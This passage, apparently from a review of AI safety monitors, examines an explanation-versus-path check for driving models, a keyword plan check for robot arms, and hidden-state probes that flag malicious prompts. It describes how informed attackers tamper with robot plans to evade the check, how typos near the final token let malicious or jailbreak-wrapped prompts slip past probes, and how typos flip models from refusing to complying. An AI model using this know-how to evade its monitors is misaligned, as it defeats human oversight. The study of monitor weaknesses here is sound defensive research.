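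### Doing without the clean image

The paper's main caveat is that the alarm needs a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. The alarm therefore works only in the experiment, and the researchers don't claim to have built a monitor that could run on the road. Such a monitor would need another reference for the same moment, one that the fog hasn't also degraded. That reference would have to stay stable when nothing is wrong and arrive before the car acts.

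Cleaning up the camera image is one way to get a reference, but simple filters don't clean it well enough. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six settings of standard filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression. The best setting reduced the average deviation by only 0.7 metres, from a starting point above 20 metres, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The filters seemed to help the worst cases and harm the mild ones, but this pattern may mean little, because extreme results tend to move towards the average on any second run. The researchers recommend training on noisy and dark images but did not test this.

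They also propose comparing each explanation with the one from a moment earlier. This could catch a sudden fault, such as mud hitting the lens. In steady fog, however, the earlier image is just as bad, and two wrong explanations will agree. A changed explanation also doesn't always indicate a fault, since explanations should change when the traffic does and sometimes change for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues saw Alpamayo's reasoning switch between turning left and turning right in consecutive steps.

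They also propose a classifier that learns from paired clean and noisy runs to predict large deviations using only the explanation. It would need clean images only in training. But it can't distinguish a noisy run from a clean one when the model writes the same sentence for both. Asking the model whether it can see well enough is no safer. Xie and colleagues found that models mention image damage only when asked directly. According to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models often claim that a partial camera view is enough to answer a driving question when the missing views would change the answer.

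A monitor can also compare the explanation with the path from the same run, so it doesn't need a second image. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built such a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5 in *Drive the Thoughts*. A language model receives the explanation, the waypoints and the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map, and judges whether the car does what the text says. On 100 explanations that human annotators had already judged reliable, the best version caught 21 of 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms in 74 matching cases. It also flagged 7 of the 9 paths that the annotators considered dangerous and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Speed is a problem because the car makes ten plans a second. The only language-reading judge that came close to that rate took about 0.1 seconds and raised 22 false alarms, compared with 4 for the best version.

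Yu and colleagues did not add noise to the images. Their check misses errors when the explanation and the plan agree, and noise would probably make such errors more common. They had already set aside a third of the original 150 explanations as unreliable, mostly because the images didn't support the text. If noise hides the car ahead, the model may write that the lane is clear and plan to keep going, and the check would find no mismatch. Checking the plan against the driver's instruction would miss this too, since a plan can fit the instruction and still be wrong about the road.

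Fog can't blur the map in Yu and colleagues' monitor, but the map shows only where the lanes are. To contradict the claim that no vehicle needs attention, a monitor would need evidence about other road users from something other than the affected cameras, such as radar.

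## A robot's written plan checked against its instruction

Unlike the alarm in the driving study, a monitor for a robot that follows written instructions can check the robot's plan against the instruction, which camera noise can't damage. If someone tells a robot arm to turn on the stove and its plan is about the cream cheese, a simple program can find the mismatch without using any image. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested such a program against image noise, image attacks and tampering with the plan.

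### Three robot models under image noise

Trinh and colleagues compared three vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm. The tasks come from LIBERO, a collection of household jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. The models differ in how they get from image to movement:

- OpenVLA-OFT, with about 7 billion parameters, computes the movement in a single pass, with no reasoning step.
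- DeepThinkVLA, with about 3 billion, writes a plan in plain text and then computes the movement from the image, the instruction and the plan.
- RD-VLA, with 0.5 billion, reasons without words. It runs its hidden states through the same layers 12 times before it moves.

Only DeepThinkVLA produces a plan that a person or a text-based monitor can read. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) includes an example plan for the stove task that ends with "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob. Turn the knob on the stove." The model writes a new plan every ten simulation steps.

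| Model | Reasoning | Success, clean images | Success, noise 0.2 | Success, image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written plan | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | Hidden, 12 rounds | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would be about 51 steps on the 0 to 255 scale and match the second-heaviest noise in the driving study. The attack is PGD-10, a standard search method that uses full access to the model and changes each brightness value by at most 8 steps. The random noise barely affected DeepThinkVLA, while the attack's smaller changes nearly halved its success.

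The written plan doesn't seem to protect DeepThinkVLA from noise. When Trinh and colleagues made the model act on an empty plan, it still completed 91.2% of tasks under noise, and the gap of 1.5 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that the measurable safety benefit of a written plan is that someone can inspect it.

RD-VLA needs a monitor most, but it produces no text for one to read. The researchers suspected that each of its 12 rounds magnified the error in the image, so they ran the model under attack with 4, 8 and 12 rounds. The error in the movement was about 49 times the size of the image change each time, and they concluded that the weakness doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But the test may have been unable to show such growth, because the attack was so strong that halving it barely changed the error (1.51 instead of 1.54). The error had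 probably reached its maximum, whereas milder noise would have left room for more rounds to increase it.

The study includes only one model of each type, and the three also differ in size, training data and the part that produces movements, so RD-VLA's collapse may not hold for hidden reasoning in general. Trinh and colleagues tried to add a second model with written plans, but they couldn't get it to complete any LIBERO tasks. All the runs were in simulation.

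### How the check scores a plan

The monitor is a consistency check. It gives each plan a weighted sum of four scores:

*s* = 0.5 × object + 0.2 × direction + 0.15 × gripper + 0.15 × syntax

A low total score is suspicious. For the object score, the program compares which of 29 LIBERO object names appear in the plan and in the instruction. The direction score depends on words such as "left" and "toward", and the gripper score on words such as "grasp" and "release". The syntax score only requires sentence structure and a minimum length. If the instruction mentions the stove but an otherwise perfect plan mentions the cream cheese instead, the object score is 0 and the total is 0.5, compared with an average of 0.867 for plans from clean runs.

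The most important part of this check compares the plan with the instruction, although Trinh and colleagues call it a plan–action check. The object score does not depend on what the arm does.

In the basic tampering test, the researchers replaced the object in DeepThinkVLA's plan with a random one from the list. The check separated these plans from untouched ones with an AUC of 0.996. The object score alone reached 1.000, while the direction, gripper and syntax scores were each at chance (0.500). Half of the formula's weight therefore contributed nothing, and the monitor was in effect only comparing object names.

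Detecting a swapped name also doesn't establish that the robot is about to do the wrong thing. DeepThinkVLA still completed 87.0% of tasks when its plans named the wrong object. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* helps to explain this result by comparing four groups of tasks. The swap lowered the completion rate by 19.3 percentage points in the group where one scene allows ten goals and only the words identify the right one. It lowered the rate by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three groups, where the scene determines more of the task.

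The same paper describes five runs of the stove task with swapped object names in the plan. The robot succeeded in the three runs where the newly named object was not in the scene, and failed in the two where the plan named the cream cheese, which was on the table. Five runs can only suggest a pattern, but the check would mark the object as wrong in all of them, including the three where the robot succeeded.

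The instruction can also be wrong, for instance because of a transcription error. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the researchers swapped the object in the instruction and had DeepThinkVLA write its plan from the altered version. Success on the original task fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they kept the faulty instruction but inserted the plan the model would have written from the correct one, success rose to 59.3%. A monitor that compares the plan with the instruction would probably get both cases wrong, accepting the faulty plan because it matches the faulty instruction and flagging the correct plan because it doesn't.

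### Testing against someone who knows the check

The check reached an AUC of 0.996 against an attacker who didn't know about it. Trinh and colleagues then tested attackers who knew what it scored. The AUC fell to 0.493, and to 0.259 in the strongest test. In the 0.493 case, with a threshold that flags 5% of untouched plans, the check caught 1.7% of tampered plans, down from 100%.

The informed attacker evaded the check without doing less damage. In a live run, ordinary swaps lowered task success by 8 percentage points, and the check flagged 98.9% of them. The informed attacker's tampering lowered success by the same amount, but the check flagged only 5.5% of those cases, slightly below the 6.3% it flagged among untouched runs. The monitor depended on a single score, and nothing else in its formula could compensate when that score failed.

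An AUC of 0.259 means that a tampered plan looked more consistent than an untouched one in about 74% of pairs. A designer could reverse the alarm to flag unusually consistent plans, but the alarm would then miss ordinary swaps, and attackers could adapt to the change.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the general case for such tests. Attacks built for other defences show little about a new one, so its designer has to test it with attacks built for it. The designer should also assume that attackers will learn how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defence may keep a small secret, such as a random number drawn afresh each time, but it should not depend on keeping its method secret. Calling a defence secure means claiming that no attack within stated limits can defeat it, and a designer can support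 that claim only by trying hard to refute it.

Carlini and colleagues extend the argument to accidents. If a determined adversary can't make a system fail, the system is unlikely to fail by chance. For a system that fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a search aimed at failures might find it.

Earlier work on defences supports this caution. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by designing attacks around each one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried to test them with such adaptive attacks. An adaptive test can prove that a defence has a weakness, but a defence may pass only because the attack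 was weak.

The problem persists in recent work on language models. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two adaptive attacks defeated both of the fixed defences it tested. It attributes this to attackers learning from every blocked attempt while the defence stays the same. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports partial protection from a guard for agents with add-on skills, even after attackers had three rounds to adapt to it. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on privacy and data flow from 43.3% to 8.3%. For attacks on the integrity of the agent's specification, it reduced the rate only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

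The attacker in the robot study is arguably unrealistic, because changing DeepThinkVLA's plan before the arm moves requires control of part of the software that runs the model. Someone with that access might be able to change the movement commands directly or switch the monitor off. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to state which attacker a defence should stop, and testers to stay within those limits. If the only concern is an accidental mix-up of names inside a trusted system, the AUC of 0.996 is the more relevant result. But a robot's mistakes often begin with what its camera records, and the check performs badly on those mistakes even when nobody knows it exists.

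### Why image noise escapes the check

At noise 0.2, the check distinguished runs with noisy images from clean runs with an AUC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the plan and the movement sharing an input. An encoder turns the camera image into numbers, which the model uses to produce both. If noise makes a bottle look like a can, the plan and the movement may be wrong in the same way, as with the hidden car in the driving example.

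This argument applies to any monitor that compares two products of the same damaged input. It applies less well to this check, because the instruction doesn't pass through the camera. If the plan named a can when the instruction named a bottle, the object score would fall. But that score hardly changed, and the average total shifted by at most 0.022 under any image noise or attack. DeepThinkVLA probably takes the object's name from the instruction, so it can write "bottle" whatever the image shows, and the plan's wording stays correct while the arm goes to the wrong place.

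Changes in the plan are also only loosely related to changes in movement. Under image attacks, larger changes in the plan's wording went with larger changes in movement, but the correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation (0.44² ≈ 0.19). The driving model also often kept the same explanation when its path changed. Noise in a shared input can damage both outputs, and they may no longer match.

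The researchers also state that an image attack can shift the average score by at most 0.133 (1 − 0.867). This limit applies only to a rise, since no score can exceed 1. An alarm depends on the score falling, and it can fall much further than 0.133, so the small measured shift is better evidence than the limit.

The task success rates change how the AUCs should be interpreted. The attacks in this table use FGSM, a single-step method that is simpler than PGD-10. Attack size is the maximum change in brightness on the 0 to 255 scale.

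| Change to the images | Tasks completed | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.05 | 93.3% | 0.625 | 20.0% |
| Noise 0.2 | 92.7% | 0.463 | 8.5% |
| Attack, 2 steps | 86.2% | 0.673 | 28.0% |
| Attack, 8 steps | 55.8% | 0.551 | 19.0% |
| Attack, 32 steps | 25.8% | 0.637 | 38.0% |

Noise at 0.2 barely changed DeepThinkVLA's success rate, so there was little reason for a monitor to raise more alarms. The check's AUC of 0.463 shows that it can't tell noisy images from clean ones, but it isn't meant to. The evidence that the check fails comes from the attacks. At 32 steps the robot failed three tasks out of four, but the check flagged only 38% of runs at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean ones. Its AUC also had no clear relation to the damage, since it was higher when the robot completed 86% of tasks than when it completed 56%.

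### Setting the threshold of a combined monitor

Because the plan revealed so little under image attacks, Trinh and colleagues added a second signal: how unusual the arm's movement is. They compared each movement with those from clean runs of the same task and ranked it from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (most unusual). If *s* is the plan's consistency and *u* the rank of the movement, the combined score at each step is

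*α*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *α*)*u*

where *α* is the weight on the plan check. With *α* = 1 the monitor only reads the plan, and with *α* = 0 it only looks at movement. If *α* = 0.5, a plan with consistency 0.9 and a movement ranked 0.98 give 0.05 + 0.49 = 0.54. The monitor flags the run if the score at any step passes a threshold.

To compare different values of *α* fairly, the researchers set a separate threshold for each, aiming for 8% false alarms on clean runs. They ran every task with three random seeds, chose the threshold on two and tested it on the third, rotating through all three. They used separate runs for testing because a threshold could suit only the runs used to choose it.

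In the main test, a flagged run counts as unsuccessful, as if the robot had stopped. Under the PGD-10 attack, DeepThinkVLA completed 49.8% of tasks with no monitor, 42.2% with the combined monitor at *α* = 0.5, and 48.8% with a monitor that read only the plan.

A badly calibrated comparison gave the opposite impression. When the researchers used a fixed threshold of 0.7 for the plan check, the combined monitor appeared to raise task success by 24.6 percentage points. But at that threshold, the plan check flagged between 40% and 67% of clean runs, five to eight times the target. Each of those flags counted as a failure, which lowered the plan check's success rate and made the combined monitor look better by comparison. With both thresholds calibrated, the combined monitor was 6.6 points worse than the plan check.

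The choice of 0.7 as the threshold was based on an earlier test, in which it caught every swapped name with no false alarms. That test averaged the scores over a whole run, whereas the combined monitor reacts to a single step, which probably explains why the results differ. A run of 300 steps contains up to 30 plans. If each of 30 plans had an independent 2% chance of causing a false alarm, about 45% of harmless runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). Developers therefore have to calibrate a threshold on the same unit, whether a step or a whole run, that will trigger the response.

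Even the calibrated comparison was only roughly matched. The actual false-alarm rates on clean runs ranged from 3.5% to 9.5%, depending on *α*.

### Task success as a yardstick for an alarm

Under the abstain-on-flag rule, a flagged run counts as unsuccessful, so a monitor can turn a success into a failure but not the reverse. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that measured task success therefore can't rise. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets the best possible result. Their finding that no value of *α* improves success follows from the rule, and the experiment measures only the size of the drop.

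The published rates also let readers work out which runs each monitor flagged. Of the 600 runs under attack, 301 failed and 299 succeeded.

| Weight on plan check (*α*) | Clean runs flagged | Failing runs flagged, of 301 | Successful runs flagged, of 299 | Task success after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 73 | 46 | 42.2% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 166 | 79 | 36.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 120 | 46 | 42.2% |
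| 0.75 | 9.0% | 100 | 42 | 42.8% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 19 | 6 | 48.8% |

The plan check looks best when monitors are compared by task success because it rarely raises an alarm. It flagged only 19 of the 301 failing runs, while the monitor that looks only at movement flagged 73 at a nearly equal false-alarm rate. The monitor with *α* = 0.25 flagged 166, more than any other, but had the lowest task success. The combined monitors caught more failures but also raised more false alarms, so it is unclear whether the plan adds anything useful to the movement signal.

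*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that separate these effects. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. The first two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. If each unflagged failing run counts as one unit of hazard, the monitor with *α* = 0.5 has a safety gain of 120/600 = 0.20, a residual hazard of 0.30 and an availability cost of 0.08. For the plan check alone, the values are 0.03, 0.47 and 0.01.

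How much availability to give up depends on the harm at stake. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Three monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. That loss of availability might be acceptable for a landing, where an error can kill people, but not for a robot that puts away dishes. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if an arm freezes while holding something hot, and Guerin and colleagues' measures account for this.

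Task success matters because people are unlikely to use a robot that keeps stopping for no reason. At *α* = 0.5, false alarms reduced success by about 8 percentage points even with no attack. But a monitor can look better on task success alone while catching fewer failures. In one group of tasks, Trinh and colleagues tested the combined monitor against an attacker who knew how it scored movement. The monitor flagged 4 of 74 failing runs, down from 8 of 48. Because it also flagged fewer successful runs, it reduced task success by 4.7 points instead of 8.7. In a second group, the monitor flagged about half of the failing runs whether or not the attacker knew the movement score. The researchers didn't test an attacker who knew both signals.

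Task failure is also a poor measure of danger, since an arm can fail to reach the bowl without causing harm, or complete its task but knock over a glass on the way. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a more direct method in which the same simulated scenarios are run with and without the monitor to count the critical errors it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. This requires deciding what the robot does after an alarm. Trinh and colleagues did not address this because they applied their monitor to recorded runs.

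Choosing a different movement instead of stopping the robot could raise task success. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the robot's model proposes several movements, and a vision-language model selects the one whose expected outcome best fits the written plan. This can make a run succeed when the first proposal would have failed. The method still relies on a correct plan, so a plan based on a misread image could lead to the wrong movement.

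Trinh and colleagues say their results show the limits of the two signals they tested, not that monitoring robots is impossible. Their plan check matches keywords, and they didn't try a trained classifier or a comparison of meaning. Both signals also come from the model's final outputs, its text and its movements. The researchers name probes on the model's hidden states as an open direction. Such probes could also help monitor models like RD-VLA that write no plan.

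## Typing errors and probes on hidden states

The check on the robot's plan could use only what the model wrote. A probe reads the model's hidden states, which depend on every character of the input, even those that don't affect its meaning. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, measures how far ordinary typing errors move the hidden states and how many harmful messages a probe then misses.

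The study's probe classifies users' messages as malicious or benign from the model's hidden state at the end of the message, before the model has begun to answer. The malicious messages include requests for harmful help and prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model abandon its instructions and follow others. Because the probe reads messages rather than plans, anything the study implies about probes that read plans is an inference.

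### How a typo changes a probe's score

A linear probe's score is the weighted sum described earlier, usually with a constant added: *s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the hidden state. The sum depends on two lengths and an angle:

*w* · *x* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos *φ*

Here *φ* is the angle between the hidden state and the probe's weight vector. David and colleagues found that a typo changes the direction of the hidden state but leaves its length about the same, so the typo can affect the score only by changing *φ*.

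Suppose ‖*w*‖ is 1, ‖*x*‖ is 10, *b* is 0 and the alarm threshold is 4. A state at 60 degrees to *w* scores 10 × cos 60° = 5, which sets off the alarm. If a typo turns the state 8 degrees further away from *w*, the score falls to 10 × cos 68° ≈ 3.7 and the probe misses the message. A turn of 8 degrees towards *w* raises the score to about 6.2. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the state can also turn without changing its angle to *w*, which leaves the score the same. The size of a rotation therefore limits how much the score can change, but the actual change also depends on the rotation's direction.

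To measure the rotation, David and colleagues replaced a letter in each of 100 ordinary prompts with its neighbour on the keyboard. They compared the hidden states before and after the change at four layers in each of three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). At the altered token, the hidden state rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. Some rotation is expected because a word with a wrong letter is a different token.

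The effect fades quickly, falling below 15% of its original size about ten tokens after the typo. The other two models show the same pattern as Llama, although Qwen's decline is less smooth at some layers. When a message contains two typos, their effects add up, and the disturbance after the second is about 1.6 to 2 times that of a single typo.

The paper doesn't establish why the effect fades. One likely reason is that the state at a later token draws on many earlier tokens, of which the altered one is only a small part. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* that models also partly repair typos. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and looked for neurons that became more active when the definition contained a typo. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons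 that responded most lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons did not lower it. Accuracy on correctly spelt definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos.

The rotation that affects the probe is the one at the position it reads, which in David and colleagues' work is the token that marks the end of the user's message. A typo ten tokens earlier turned the state there by only 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a more unusual character turned it by 26.4 degrees. That is about three-quarters of the average angle between the states at the end of two different messages, which is 34.6 degrees. In their closing discussion, David and colleagues apply the figure of 43 to 56 degrees to the readout position, but they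 measured it at the altered token.

### The loss at a fixed false-alarm rate

For the main test, David and colleagues assembled 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B using four-fifths of the messages as originally typed, then tested it on the rest, rotating the split so that every message was tested once. For the altered version of the test, they added up to five errors near the end of each message: a typo in the last word and another a few words earlier, a stray capital, and wrong or missing final punctuation. The changes averaged about 3.3 character edits per message.

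| Test messages | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally typed | 97.4% | 99.5% | 0.998 |
| With typing errors | 85.4% | 96.7% | 0.9925 |

Out of 1,000 malicious messages, the probe missed 26 when they were typed correctly and 146 when they contained typing errors. The AUC barely changes, for the same reason as in the earlier bell-curve example.

Resetting the threshold can't restore the original performance. David and colleagues got the 85.4% after they had already reset the threshold on the altered messages to flag exactly 1% of the benign ones. If the typing errors had lowered every score by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount would have separated the messages as well as before.

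Instead, the errors changed a minority of scores by a lot. The median malicious message's score did not change, but one in twenty malicious messages had their scores fall by 0.49 or more, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. One in twenty benign messages had their scores rise by 0.185 or more. A threshold low enough to catch the malicious messages whose scores fell by about half the scale would also flag many benign ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe catches slightly fewer malicious messages with the errors than it caught at 1% without them.

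A rotation in a random direction would barely affect the score, as calculated earlier, so these large drops probably mean that the typing errors moved the state partly along *w* for some messages. David and colleagues leave open whether typos tend to move hidden states in a common direction.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the rotation they measured. They measured it using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, but in the main test a typo could also split a word into more tokens, and they didn't separate the two effects.

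### How often people type like this

David and colleagues say that each error is one that people make when they type in a hurry, but they don't claim that people make this particular combination. To justify such tests, they cite a finding that over 40% of user inputs contain typing errors or grammatical noise. The figure comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to label 500 messages to a chatbot. The count also includes messages with unrelated content, so the share with typing errors may be much smaller. Fewer still will have several errors in the last few words, where the probe is sensitive.

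The 12-point loss therefore comes from a stress test, and the average loss in ordinary use is probably much smaller. The researchers put the errors near the end because they knew this would affect the readout, but they didn't choose the edits that would lower each message's score the most. An adaptive attacker could choose those edits and might cause a larger loss.

### Messages from unfamiliar sources

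The main test used new messages from datasets the probe had been trained on. David and colleagues also trained the probe on all the datasets except one and tested it on the remaining one, a method Fomin had used in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Across the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign messages, the probe detected an average of only 38.9% of correctly typed malicious messages at 1% FPR, and 35.4% of those with typing errors.

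The loss from typing errors looks small here mainly because the probe already caught few malicious messages without them, only 0.5% in one dataset. Where the probe still worked well, typing errors lowered its catch rate about as much as before, from 93.5% to 85.4% in one dataset and from 82.4% to 71.2% in another.

For this probe, then, distribution shift is a bigger problem than typing errors. It also causes false alarms. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, every type of probe that David and colleagues tried flagged more than 97% of the messages in an unfamiliar dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. This is worrying for agent monitoring, because most of what agents do is use tools.

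David and colleagues conclude that their probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and surface features of the datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up on similar probes, David and Fomin (2026) do not claim that the probes detect harmfulness itself. A probe that relies partly on surface features would probably perform worse when typing errors change the surface text.

### Reading more than one token

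If a typo disturbs mainly the tokens around it, a probe that reads the whole message should be less affected. David and colleagues took several designs from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind about the probes that monitor requests to the company's Gemini model. Each design passes every token's hidden state through a small neural network and combines the results into one score:

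- An averaging network gives every token the same weight.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average. A token's weight is proportional to exp(*q* · *y*), where *y* is the network's output for that token and *q* is a vector the probe has learned, so some tokens count far more than others.
- A maximum-pooling probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, has several scoring vectors. For each one it keeps only the highest-scoring token, then adds up these maxima.

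David and colleagues tested these designs on the errors near the end and on much heavier noise, a typo in every second word. They also tested a linear probe that averages the last 16 tokens. The table gives each probe's change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points, from its result on correctly typed messages.

| Probe | Tokens read | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
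| Linear | Last one | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, averaged | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Averaging network | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum pooling | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Reading the whole message almost eliminates the loss from typing errors near the end. The model still contains the information that the message is malicious, and the errors only disrupt the one place where the linear probe reads it.

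A more powerful classifier doesn't reliably help if it still reads only the last token. David and colleagues tried a small neural network there, and it lost 12.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found a similar result for harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get them past a model's safeguards, which is a much larger change than a typo. Probes at the last token missed many of these requests in three language models. Making the probe 16 times as wide raised detection by about 6 points in one model and 1 in another, and lowered it by 8 in the third.

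With a typo in every second word, the probe's design matters much more. Suppose a message has 20 tokens, of which one scores 8 and the others 0. The average is 0.4 and the maximum is 8. If typos lower the scores of ten other tokens by 1 each, the average falls to −0.1 while the maximum is still 8. David and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results, which is that attention and maximum pooling can rely on tokens that remain informative, while an even average includes all the damaged ones.

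This explanation is incomplete, because the linear probe on the last 16 tokens also weights them evenly and lost only 4.5 points. The averaging network differs from that probe by reading the whole message and by using a neural network. David and colleagues didn't test a linear average over the whole message, so they couldn't separate the two effects. There is also little evidence that attention and maximum pooling are better than the 16-token average under this kind of noise, because their results varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points between test rounds, more than the gap of 0.6 to 0.7 points.

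Typos in every second word reduced the last-token probe's performance less than the errors near the end did, even though they damage far more of the message. They don't change the final punctuation and probably miss the last word in about half of the messages, so the tokens nearest the readout often stay intact.

Running an existing last-token probe on every token and taking the highest score can cause too many false alarms. When Doda tried this, the probe caught every wrapped request but also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That probe was trained only on final tokens, whereas the maximum-pooling probe in the typing study was trained on whole messages and used a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

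Reading more tokens may also not help every kind of probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in ten language models. The AUC fell when they added typos and stray punctuation, even though they trained new probes on the altered statements. Their probes read only the last token, so that position may explain part of the drop. But when they asked the models directly whether a statement was true, which doesn't depend on where a probe reads, the answers also became less accurate as the text became more unusual. Noise seems to damage the models' information about whether a statement is true, as well as the signal at the token a probe reads.

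### Whether the meaning stayed the same

If a probe stops flagging a prompt after a typing error, that counts against the probe only if the prompt should still be flagged. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of "Crance". The typing error rotates the hidden state at the readout position by 44.2 degrees, but the model replies that the user probably meant France and gives the right answer. To check more widely whether typing errors change the responses, David and colleagues gave all three models 100 prompts, half malicious, in their original form and with each kind of typing error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged how the responses compared.

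The judge found that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of the 594 pairs it assessed, but that the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. These totals combine two quite different kinds of noise, which the published rates for each model make it possible to separate:

| Typing errors | Same intent | Equivalent response |
|---|---|---|
| Near the end | 99% | 88% |
| In every second word | 91% | 66% |

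The premise holds well for errors near the end. The 12-point loss can't be due to a change in meaning if the models misread the intent in only about 1% of cases. The 88% figure for equivalent responses is harder to interpret. A language model that starts its answer with a different word can produce a noticeably different text, and the judge may be stricter about some differences than a person would be. The researchers don't report how often the judge agreed with people, or how often it called two acceptable answers to the same prompt different.

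With typos in every second word, a third of the responses changed in substance. A human reader would usually still recognise what the user wanted, so the label "malicious" remains correct and a probe that misses the message has made a mistake. But the model's behaviour is sometimes more dangerous. Among 294 pairs with malicious prompts, the model switched from refusing to complying in 15 and from complying to refusing in 12. Most of the switches to compliance occurred with typos in every second word. A monitor is most valuable when the model's own refusal has failed, but the paper doesn't report whether the probe missed the messages in those 15 pairs.

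### From messages to plans

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes probes that track a model's hidden states through the prompt and the chain of thought to predict what the model will finally do. No one has repeated the typing experiment on these probes, but the results on user messages suggest that the effect of typing errors would depend on where the probe reads.

A probe that reads a single state just before the model starts to reason would have the same weakness as the one in *Latent Undertow*. For an agent, the text just before that point may come from a web page or a tool instead of a user, and it can contain errors too. A probe that reads states well into the chain of thought should be less vulnerable, because the direct effect of a typo has mostly faded after ten tokens and the model's own writing contains few typos.

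Typos may also affect a probe indirectly, by changing the reasoning and therefore every hidden state that follows. This is plausible because the heavier noise changed the response in a third of cases. The probe would then be reading a different plan, which an experimenter would have to label again. David and colleagues could keep the original labels because the typos didn't change the user's intent.

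## Training a probe on noisy copies

The linear probe that lost 12 points to typing errors was trained only on correctly typed messages. A natural remedy is to add errors to the training data so that the probe also learns to classify misspelt messages. How much this helps depends on whether the messages it is later used on, and the errors in them, resemble those in the training data.

### Average loss and worst loss

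Developers train a probe by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the probe's predictions get worse. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Noise-augmented training keeps the loss and changes the examples. For each training message, a program draws a random perturbation, such as a typo in the last word, and applies it. It keeps the label, because a malicious request with a typo is still malicious. It then adjusts the probe's weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered message. Over many draws, this minimises

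Σᵢ E[*L*(*T*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)]

where *x*ᵢ is a training message, *y*ᵢ its label, *T* a random perturbation and *L* the loss. E stands for the average over draws of *T*.

Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum over all perturbations *t* within a set limit:

Σᵢ max *L*(*t*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The limit on how much an input may be altered can be a distance for hidden states or a list of permitted edits for text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as minimising the loss on examples built to attack the model in its current state. The worst edit for one version of a probe may be harmless to the next, so the search must be repeated as the weights change, which takes more compute than drawing edits at random.

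Suppose a malicious message can contain one of three typos, and the probe rates it 95%, 90% or 30% likely to be malicious, depending on the typo. The losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 1.20. Noise-augmented training minimizes their average, 0.45, while adversarial training minimizes the largest, 1.20. If the third typo came up only once in 100 draws and the first came up in the other 99, the average would be just 0.06, and noise-augmented training would do little to correct the error. The largest loss would still be 1.20. A probe trained on random edits can therefore do well on average and still have rare failures that an adaptive attacker could find.

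### What Gaussian noise does to a linear probe

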